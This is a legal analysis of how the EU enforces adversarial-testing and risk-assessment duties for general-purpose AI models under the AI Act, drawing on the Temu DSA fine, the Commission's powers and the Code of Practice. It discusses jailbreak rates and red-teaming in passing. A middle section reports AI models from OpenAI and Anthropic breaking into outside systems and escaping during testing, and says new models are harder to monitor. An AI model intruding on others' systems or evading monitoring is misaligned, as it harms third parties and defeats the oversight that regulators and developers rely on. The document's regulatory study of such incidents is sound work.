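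Firms can also treat benchmarks as a box-ticking exercise at least as easily as adversarial tests. A developer can choose the benchmarks on which its model does well, train the model on similar questions and publish the average. Prandi and colleagues point to research suggesting that high scores on safety benchmarks often result from a model's general ability rather than from any safety work. If the worry is that firms will do only the minimum, letting them substitute a benchmark for an adversarial test lowers that minimum.

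Some developers already do far more than a minimal legal duty would require. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and says it reproduces, fixes and retests reported jailbreaks. A legal duty would change little for such a company, but would matter more for one that would otherwise do almost nothing. AISI found that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort developers put into them, which suggests that the models of companies that do little are the most likely to fail.

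The objection is stronger against a badly written duty to test than against having a duty at all. Under the EU's detailed rules for threat-led tests, a bank cannot comply with an afternoon's work. AI testing is too young for rules that detailed, but a law could at least require providers to record how many attempts their testers made, how long they worked and what the cheapest successful attack cost. A firm could still run a poor test, but it would have to keep a written record of the evidence.

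## How regulators judge whether a risk assessment was good enough

A regulator can quickly establish that a firm never ran a required test, but it is harder to show that a firm assessed a risk badly, because the firm can point to a long report and defend its choice of method. Even so, in May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment, under a law that doesn't specify any test. The Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks since 2 August 2026, but by early December it had publicly used only its mildest power, the request for information.

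### The duty to assess in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms, which average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks from their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. "Systemic risk" has a different meaning here than in the rules for banks or advanced AI models, and includes the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children.

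The platform chooses the method, such as surveying its users, buying its own products or consulting experts. But the assessment must be specific to its services and consider how severe and probable each risk is. It must also consider features such as recommender systems, the programs that choose what each user sees. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks identified. Platforms therefore have a motive to underestimate risks, because a risk that looks small requires cheaper measures.

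### The case against Temu

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Temu in October 2024 and reached preliminary findings in July 2025. Its final decision, announced in *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), found three faults in the company's 2024 risk assessment. Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of evidence about its own service. It had also seriously underestimated how often consumers come across illegal items, and had not properly assessed how its recommender systems and influencer promotions could spread them.

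Much of the evidence came from mystery shopping. An independent testing organisation examined products from Temu on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Data from customs and market surveillance authorities also showed high rates of non-compliance.

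The announcement gives no exact failure rates, and a sample of chargers and toys cannot show how common illegal goods are across the whole marketplace. But the Commission only needed to show that Temu's estimate was far too low and that Temu had neglected evidence about its own shop. The shopping exercise helped with both points, because Temu could have bought and tested the same chargers itself.

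Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment under the DSA and did not reflect its current systems, according to NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million*. That may justify a smaller fine, but it is a poor defence to the breach. If later improvements excused an earlier failure, a platform could put off the work until a regulator complained.

The fine was the second under the DSA and the largest so far, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The first, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, concerned other duties, such as giving researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Brussels Signal, 2026). Temu also had to submit a plan by 28 August for correcting its assessment. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide. Temu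 may face recurring penalties if it does not comply.

### What carries over to AI models

The Temu decision, made under the Digital Services Act, does not bind the Commission when it applies the AI Act. But the Commission enforces both laws, and each of Temu's faults has a plausible counterpart in AI.

| Fault in Temu's assessment | Comparable fault in an AI provider's assessment |
|---|---|
| General information about e-commerce | Published research on language models, with no tests of the provider's own model |
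| Illegal items far more common than estimated | A claim that jailbreaks work once in 10,000 attempts, when outsiders succeed once in 50 |
| No proper analysis of recommendations and influencers | Tests of the model alone, although customers use it with a web browser and a payment tool |

The comparison between toys and AI models is weakest on evidence. EU law limits the amount of certain chemicals in toys, so a laboratory test can show that a toy is illegal. No law sets a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. If officials got past a model's safeguards in 3% of attempts, they would still have to argue that this meant the provider's risk assessment was inadequate.

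Regulators can buy a sample of chargers and count how many are unsafe. They can't count how often AI models help cause a catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened yet. They can test what a model is able to do and how well its safeguards hold, but sampling products can't confirm a provider's estimate that only a few hundred people could turn the model's advice into a weapon.

Article 34 of the DSA expressly requires an assessment specific to the service, while the AI Act's duty to assess systemic risks does not include those words. A provider would find it hard to defend an assessment that hardly mentions its model, but the Commission would have to derive the requirement for specificity from the duty's purpose. Article 55 of the AI Act does, however, name adversarial testing as a separate duty, so if a provider has run no adversarial test at all, the Commission does not need the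 kind of argument about quality used in the Temu case.

How quickly regulators decide may matter more than any of this. The Temu case took 19 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine. A leading AI developer can release several new models in that time, so a decision that took as long might find fault with the risk assessment of a model that few people still use.

### Asking for records

Suppose a provider concludes from published studies and a benchmark that its new model poses little biological risk, but nobody has tried to attack the model.

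Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that providers of general-purpose AI models must keep under the Act, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false answers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first.

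In the example, the Commission asks for the records of adversarial testing and the provider has none, which is enough to reveal a breach of the testing duty. If the provider invents a red-team exercise, it commits a second breach by supplying false information, and it remains responsible even if its lawyers sent the reply.

The documents are less useful for judging the conclusion that the biological risk is low, because benchmark scores can be accurate and still miss a weakness that only an attack would reveal.

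### Testing the model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It may do so to check a provider's compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In this second case, the Office does not have to show that a provider's answers were inadequate. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

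An evaluation can be the AI equivalent of mystery shopping. Suppose the provider reports that its safeguards fail in 1% of attempts, and the Office's experts succeed in 5 of 50 independent attempts of the same kind. If the provider's figure were right, the chance of at least five successes would be

1 − Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(50−*k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.015%

That is about 1 in 7,000, so a small test can discredit an optimistic figure, although 50 attempts are too few to establish the true rate. The provider would probably reply that the experts were more skilled than its own testers. This might explain the difference, but the provider would also be admitting that it had not considered skilled attackers in its assessment.

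The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation allows the Commission to ask for access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. This access may match that of the provider's own employees, which is far more than most outside evaluators get.

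The Commission may also make a provider switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, so that the provider cannot study the test questions.

When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, as well as any shared ownership, management, staff or resources. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could make the choice harder because the people with the most experience of testing leading models often gained it by working with the developers. A provider can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

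### Requiring changes or withdrawal

Article 93 allows the European Commission to request three kinds of measure from a provider, which risks a fine if it refuses.

- The provider may have to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative.
- It may have to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
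- It may have to restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it.

The compliance measures in the first point of Article 93 do not extend to Article 55, which requires adversarial testing. The Commission can fine a provider for skipping this testing, but Article 93 gives it no express power to order it. The Commission could get much the same result indirectly. For example, if the AI Office's own evaluation showed that a model gave dangerous biological advice, the Commission could require better safeguards, and the provider could hardly show that they worked without adversarial testing. The Commission could also keep the model off the market in the meantime if this was "necessary and appropriate".

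A provider can also offer to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding and close the proceedings. If the provider breaks its commitment, the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen them.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and prima facie evidence that the provider has broken the law. This may be the most important power for fast-moving technology, since a fine imposed two years later would not stop people from using a dangerous model in the meantime.

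### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The maximum under California's AI law is $1 million per violation.

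ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds for a fine. The provider may have infringed the Act, mishandled a request for information, failed to carry out a measure or refused access to a model. In each case it must have acted intentionally or negligently.

That condition matters little if a provider skipped adversarial testing, because Article 55 explicitly requires it. It matters much more in a dispute over the quality of an assessment. A provider can carefully assess a risk as low and still be wrong. The Commission would then have to show that a careful provider would have done better, perhaps by pointing to a standard test that competitors use. Negligence is easier to establish where the provider, like Temu with its chargers, ignored evidence it could have obtained cheaply.

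Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. It normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. A request for information or another investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and the period is suspended while a court case is pending.

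According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so regulators cannot yet fine them for a missing test of those models.

### What the Commission has done so far

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Commission spokesperson said it would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

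An occasion to use those powers soon arose. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed the three intrusions by its Claude models. Officials quoted in a news report on the website of Euronext, a stock exchange operator, said both companies had told the Commission before telling the public.

In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 11 September a spokesperson warned that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall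 AI models", quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

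More detail emerged in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about changes is a good one, because a provider would struggle to defend a risk assessment that it left unchanged after such an incident.

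Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Two legal obstacles

Any case over the summer's incidents would face a dispute over whether the Act applies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents during testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

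The wording of Article 55 supports that view, because it expressly includes risks from a model's development. The companies could argue that this covers only further development of models already on the market. Whether Article 55 applied would then depend largely on whether the models involved were on the market when they escaped. This reading would leave a large gap, because a model can attack an outside organisation before its developer puts it on the market.

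Timing also makes a fine difficult, because the companies disclosed these incidents in July and the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The duty to assess systemic risks already applied, but the companies could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company kept relying on an inadequate assessment after 2 August.

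If a case gets past both obstacles, it could become the AI Act's version of the Temu case. The escapes would be strong evidence that the companies had underestimated what their agents could do during a test, but not proof, because an unlikely accident can follow a sound assessment. The Commission would need to examine what the companies knew beforehand, which tests they had run and whether they had considered that an agent might escape.

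### Checking what providers declare

In November 2026 three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders calling for full enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they ask the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where needed, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify these, including how much computing power a provider used and what results its evaluations produced.

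A provider could avoid the duty to test by understating the computing used in training, which would make a model appear to fall below the threshold for the strictest rules. A reported test result is also hard to judge if nobody outside the company has seen how the model performed.

The EU already has most of the legal power it needs to check providers' test results, but it may not have the staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), barely more than the number of companies that received requests in August. That is too few to repeat every test the leading developers run, but with outside experts the unit could repeat a few at random and compare the results with what the provider reported. The Act's second ground for an evaluation, investigating systemic risk, seems broad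 enough to allow such spot checks. Even a handful a year would make it riskier for providers to exaggerate, since they could not know which figures the unit would check.

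## Whether following the softer Code satisfies the Act

When the Commission asks a signatory of the Code of Practice for its test records, the signatory will probably reply that it followed the Code. That reply helps in a dispute about how well the signatory tested, but it is unlikely to help if the signatory did no adversarial testing, because Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires such testing and a voluntary code cannot remove a legal duty. No court appears to have ruled on this, though, and the signatory would have respectable arguments.

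### What the Act lets a signatory do

Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act allows providers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance with the duties in Article 55(1) until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Recital 117 describes codes as a "central tool" but leaves providers free to choose another route.

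The Commission published its opinion on the Code, C(2025) 5361, on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply. It concluded that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). The Commission noted that the Code has no formal key performance indicators but accepted its reporting commitments as sufficient for now, and it can still reassess the Code. The Code highlights red-teaming and adversarial testing among other evaluations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Board assessed the Code separately, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that both bodies confirmed it as "an adequate voluntary tool".

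Before it was amended in July 2026, the EU AI Act required the AI Office and the Board to assess codes together. *Article 56* now gives the task to the Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, the amendment mainly changed the Board's role from joint assessor to adviser.

In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) treats adherence to a code "assessed as adequate" as sufficient. Article 55(2) still refers to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the amendment also ended the Commission's power to approve codes. A very literal reader could conclude that no approved code exists and that every provider must therefore show alternative means of compliance. The Commission's reading fits better with a law that still lets providers rely on codes.

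Article 56 also lets the Commission adopt binding "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if it finds a code inadequate. The provision opens with a deadline of 2 August 2025, and it is unclear whether the Commission can still adopt these rules if it finds a code inadequate after that date. If it can, it could replace the Code's list of example methods with a compulsory test.

### What signing is worth in practice

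The European Commission says in its guidelines that, for signatories, it will "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence" to the Code. When it sets a fine, it may also treat commitments that a provider has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor. Providers that have not signed must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures comply with the Act. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

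Signing the Code does not by itself demonstrate compliance with the Act, since these benefits depend on carrying out the commitments. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission also promised to presume good faith, only until August 2026, if companies needed time to implement everything.

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it can use the Code to show compliance with Article 55 but has to show compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta is not on the list.

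### The presumption that the Code does not give

Recital 117 attaches the presumption of conformity only to European harmonised standards, not to codes of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) wrongly says that following the Code "provides a presumption of conformity", and LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024) makes the same mistake about codes of practice in general. The recital discusses codes and the presumption within a few lines of each other, which may explain the confusion.

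Under the Commission's guidelines, compliance with a harmonised standard grants the presumption of conformity, "as opposed to adherence to a code of practice". The Code's own first objective, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The law firm Mishcon de Reya correctly made this point within two weeks of the Code's publication, in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

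The AI Act's other code, on marking AI-generated content, works the same way. On 8 July 2026 the Commission concluded that it adequately covers the relevant duties, and the Board agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). But *Watermarking* (2026) explains that following that code neither conclusively proves compliance nor creates a presumption of it, so finding a code adequate does not make it a harmonised standard.

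A standard gets legal effect when the EU cites it in its Official Journal, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). Suppose a future standard required five specialists to red-team a model for two weeks. A provider that had done this would show its records, and the Commission would have to explain why the testing still fell short of the Act. A provider that did the same testing under the Code would have good evidence, but the Commission could weigh it against everything else it knew.

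The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the Commission must prove a breach before it can fine anyone. The difference matters most when the evidence about a test's quality is evenly balanced.

Harmonised standards are also more precise about what they cover. An annex matches their requirements to particular legal provisions, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check that annex. Drafters label each clause as either informative or normative, and a firm must follow the normative clauses to conform. The Code has no such labels and does not link any measure specifically to the duty to test adversarially.

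In a standard, a list of example methods would probably be informative rather than normative. So even if the EU adopted the Code word for word as a harmonised standard, a provider that picked only benchmarks from the list might still not be presumed to have fulfilled the duty to test adversarially.

The Commission advertises the Code as offering "more legal certainty" than other methods, while Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) warns that it "does not provide legal certainty". Both can be right, because a signatory knows better than other providers what the Commission will look at but has no guarantee that it will be found compliant.

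### Why following the Code might be enough

Article 55(2) lets providers use a code to demonstrate compliance with their duties, and it does not exclude adversarial testing. The Commission had to decide whether the Code covers those duties, and concluded that it does. If a provider could follow the whole Code and still breach the first duty in Article 55, that conclusion would look wrong, and providers could hardly "rely on" the Code as the Act allows.

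The Code is also stricter than its list of example methods suggests, because it requires open-ended testing and tests of safeguards under adversarial pressure. Leading models' safeguards generally include training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A signatory that tests those refusals properly will have people or programs try to get around them, which is adversarial testing of the model even if the signatory files the results under "mitigations".

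A provider seems to have only two ways to follow the whole Code without attacking the model. It might rely on a separate filter, so that its testers attack the filter instead of the model. Or it might conclude that the model has no dangerous capabilities and therefore needs no safeguards.

Even then, the Code's purpose weighs against skipping adversarial testing. One of its stated objectives is to ensure that providers comply with their obligations under the Act, and its preamble calls for an interpretation that serves its aims. Where the Code offers a choice of methods, a signatory should therefore choose a combination that satisfies the Act. This is a good argument that following the Code, properly read, satisfies the Act, but it does not help a provider that skipped adversarial testing, because on this reading that provider has also misapplied the Code.

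Such a provider might have a stronger argument based on fairness. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will set fines. The Commission cannot depart from those rules in an individual case without a reason compatible with equal treatment. A signatory could object if the Commission fined it without considering whether it had followed the Code.

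Although the Commission promised to focus on adherence to the Code, it did not promise to ignore the Act, so the objection seems more likely to reduce a fine than to cancel it.

### Why it might not be enough

Article 55(2) lets a provider use the Code to demonstrate that it has fulfilled the duties in Article 55(1), which include conducting and documenting adversarial testing. If the provider's own records show that nobody did any testing, it cannot use the Code to demonstrate that it fulfilled those duties.

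The Commission's opinion cannot change the duty either, because only the EU's legislators can amend Article 55. Even the deleted approval procedure would have produced only an implementing act, which ranks below the law it implements.

The European Commission describes the Code, in questions and answers last updated on 20 July 2026, as guidance that "does not impose obligations". If the Code cannot create a duty, it would be odd for following it to remove one that the Act imposes. The description also helps signatories, because if the Code adds nothing to the law, a company that breaks one of the Code's commitments has not automatically broken the Act.

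A provider probably can't justify skipping an attack on the model by arguing that its risk assessment was so thorough that an attack would have added nothing. Point (b) already requires that assessment. If it also satisfied point (a), point (a) would have no effect, and courts avoid interpretations with that result.

This reading is consistent with the adequacy opinion. A code can cover a duty by providing suitable methods for fulfilling it, even if some selections of methods it permits would be insufficient. The Code lists red teaming and sets standards for the quality of evaluations, so a provider that wants to comply with point (a) can find most of what it needs there.

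The case against the provider is stronger if it ran no adversarial test. If it did run one, the Code is much more useful to its defence, because Article 55 largely leaves open how good the testing must be. A signatory that met the Code's standards can point to a description of good practice that the Commission has endorsed. The Commission could still find fault with the test, but it would have to explain why the method it recommended was inadequate.

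### What EU judges have done with soft law and standards

In *Grimaldi* (1989), an Italian worker in Belgium relied on Commission recommendations about occupational diseases to claim compensation for a hand condition. The Court of Justice held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national courts had to take them into consideration, particularly where they helped to interpret national law or supplemented binding EU rules.

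*James Elliott* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Dublin that was damaged when stone under its floors, which contained pyrite, swelled. The builder argued that the stone did not meet a harmonised standard. The Court held that the standard was part of EU law, although a private organisation had written it, and that the Court could therefore interpret it. Its reasons included the Commission's role in requesting and supervising the standard and the publication of the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The Court also accepted that a manufacturer could prove compliance with the underlying law by other means. The presumption attached to the standard did not settle whether the stone was good enough under Irish contract law.

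The Code partly resembles that standard. The AI Office appointed the 13 independent experts who led the drafting, and the Commission assessed the result. This resemblance might persuade the Court to interpret the Code if a case depended on it. But the Code lacks the citation that gives a standard its legal effect, and the legislators deliberately gave codes a weaker role.

*Grimaldi* is the closer precedent, although it concerned national courts and the Code is not formally a Commission recommendation. By analogy, a judge would consult the Code to decide what "state of the art" means for an evaluation of a model's biological capabilities, but would not use it to disregard the words "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" in Article 55.

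Reliance on the Code could still affect the penalty, because a fine requires intent or negligence. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court refused to excuse cartel members who had relied on legal advice and a national decision. A signatory would have a somewhat better excuse, since the Commission, which imposes the fine, also endorsed the Code. But the Act expressly requires adversarial testing, and the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a company with a competent legal department would struggle to show that it had not been negligent.

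### What is settled and what is not

Signing the Code is voluntary and creates no presumption of conformity. The Commission can fine a signatory that breaches the Act. The duties in points (a) and (b) are separate, and neither requires testers from outside the company.

How much adversarial testing is enough is open to interpretation, as is when a test of an earlier version counts for an update. A provider that follows every measure in the Code probably still breaches point (a) if nobody adversarially tests the model, but this too is open to interpretation, and the adequacy opinion gives the provider a genuine defence.

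The *Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) is the first scholarly commentary devoted to this part of the Act. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The contributors set out the best arguments on each side and say so when they prefer one. This approach is sensible for a phrase like "reflecting the state of the art", which two competent lawyers could apply differently to the same test. There is much less room for disagreement about whether a provider has run an adversarial test at all.

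A court ruling may be years away. The Commission would most likely have to fine a provider first, and the provider would have to challenge the fine. The Commission has not yet announced any formal proceedings.

### Four providers

Suppose four companies each released a new model with systemic risk on the EU market in October 2026. The duties would apply to all four, and the table gives the likely results.

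| Provider | Adversarial testing, point (a) | Risk assessment, point (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory that red-teams internally | Probably fulfilled | Probably fulfilled, if it acts on what it finds |
| Signatory that runs only benchmarks and open-ended trials | Probably breached | Doubtful for a leading model |
| Signatory that uses the exemption for similar models | Fulfilled only if the new model also gets an adversarial test | Probably fulfilled, if the comparison is sound |
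| Non-signatory that uses its own methods | Fulfilled, if these include a serious adversarial test | Depends on the assessment, with more to explain |

### The signatory that red-teams internally

Twelve employees attack the model for four weeks. They record 6,000 attempts, nine of which produce useful advice on weapons. Engineers fix the weaknesses, and the team tries again.

This provider has probably fulfilled point (a), because the Act accepts internal testers. To fulfil point (b), it must also assess and reduce the risk that the nine successes revealed. If it filed the results and released the model unchanged, it might have breached the duty to mitigate systemic risks even if the test itself was good.

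A provider that tests only with its own employees has difficulty mainly with the Code, which also requires external evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies. If neither applies, the provider has departed from the Code without clearly breaching the Act. It would lose some of the benefit of signing, and the Commission might ask why its own employees were enough. The guidelines allow some leeway because the Commission plans to consider that the field of external evaluators is still developing. That leeway will presumably shrink as the field matures.

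The provider should keep each prompt and answer with the date and the model version. It should record who the testers were, how many hours they worked, what access they had, and what happened when they repeated the successful attacks after the fixes. If it looked for outside evaluators and found none, it needs records of the public call, the dates and the replies.

### The signatory that runs only benchmarks and open-ended trials

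A second company asks its model 5,000 questions and then watches it do simulated office work for a week, but never tries to provoke a failure.

The company has probably breached point (a). It may also have departed from the Code without noticing, because the Code requires adversarial testing of the model's refusals if the model's safety depends on them. The company can claim to have followed the whole Code only if it relies instead on a separate filter that it tested adversarially, or on a finding that the model lacks dangerous capabilities.

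The company's testing might still count as adversarial, depending on the details. If 200 of the 5,000 questions were known jailbreaks, the company did deliberately try to make the model misbehave, even if it called the exercise a benchmark. The dispute would then be about whether the testing was good enough. A fixed list of published attacks would be hard to defend as the state of the art for a leading model. A trial in which someone spent the week trying to persuade the model to steal files was also adversarial, whatever the company called it.

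Whether benchmarks satisfy point (b) depends on the model. They might be enough to show that a model only just above the computing threshold cannot help with a biological attack. But common benchmarks barely test the relevant dangers of the most capable models. The Commission could argue that the company behind such a model failed to gather evidence about its own product that it could easily have obtained, as it argued against Temu under a different law.

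The Commission may not pursue such a company soon, because it has promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code. But businesses that build products on the model can file a complaint with the AI Office about a breach of the Act, and a serious incident would also prompt questions about testing.

The company should search its logs for any testing that was adversarial in substance and preserve those records. It should also record why it thought its methods were appropriate for each risk. If it finds no adversarial testing, it should run a proper test now and date it truthfully. A late test does not cure the earlier breach, but it stops the breach from continuing, and a shorter breach should mean a lower fine.

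### The signatory that relies on the exemption for similar models

A third company judges its new model "similarly safe" to one that outside evaluators have already tested, so it skips a new outside evaluation. The Code allows this if the comparison meets the Code's conditions.

The Act never required the outside evaluation, so omitting it does not affect the company's compliance with point (a). But the company cannot use the exemption to skip adversarial testing altogether. If its own staff attacked the new model, it has probably complied. If it only reused the old model's red-team report, compliance depends largely on how the two models are related.

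Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that the same provider develops further after the large initial training run is still the same model. If the company trained a model in January, red-teamed it in March and released a slightly adjusted version in October, it can argue that the March test covered the same model. Article 55 sets no interval for repeating the test. But if the October model came from a new training run, the March test covered a different model, even if both score 60% on every benchmark, and the company has probably breached point (a).

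Point (b) depends less on that distinction. The company has to assess the risks of what it actually sells, and a small adjustment can weaken a safeguard without changing any benchmark score. A careful comparison with a well-tested predecessor is a reasonable part of that assessment, but it becomes unreliable if the predecessor was itself exempt from outside evaluation.

The file should contain both models' scores with their margins of error, the reasons for expecting no new way to cause harm, evidence that the older model still qualifies as a reference, and the records of an adversarial test of the version on sale. Even a few days of new attacks on the October version would remove most of the legal doubt about point (a).

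### The non-signatory that uses other means

The fourth company has refused to sign. It hires a contractor to red-team the model for three weeks and assesses the risks using its own method.

This is lawful. Under recital 117, providers may use alternative means if they "choose not to rely" on a code, so the refusal alone is not evidence of a breach. If the contractor was competent and kept records, the company has probably fulfilled point (a). Its legal position on that point is stronger than that of a signatory that never ran adversarial tests on its model.

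Point (b) will take more explaining, because a signatory can show that it followed each step of the Code's process, while this company first has to persuade officials that its own process makes sense. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. The gap analysis is only an example, and the guidelines do not bind providers, but the company would be unwise to skip it without something equally clear to offer.

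A useful gap analysis would focus on where the company's method differs from the Code. Three weeks is 15 business days, for example, while the Code suggests 20. The company could justify the shorter period by explaining that its contractor used several teams at once, or that the model closely resembled one the contractor had already studied. It should also describe any risk that the Code covers and its own method does not, because officials will find the omission anyway.

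The company needs the same attack logs as a signatory, plus the contract, to show what it asked the contractor to test and whether it placed anything off limits. Since the Commission expects to ask non-signatories about changes throughout a model's life, the company should keep a dated list of every significant update and the tests that followed. If it is fined, it cannot ask for a reduction for carrying out commitments under the Code.
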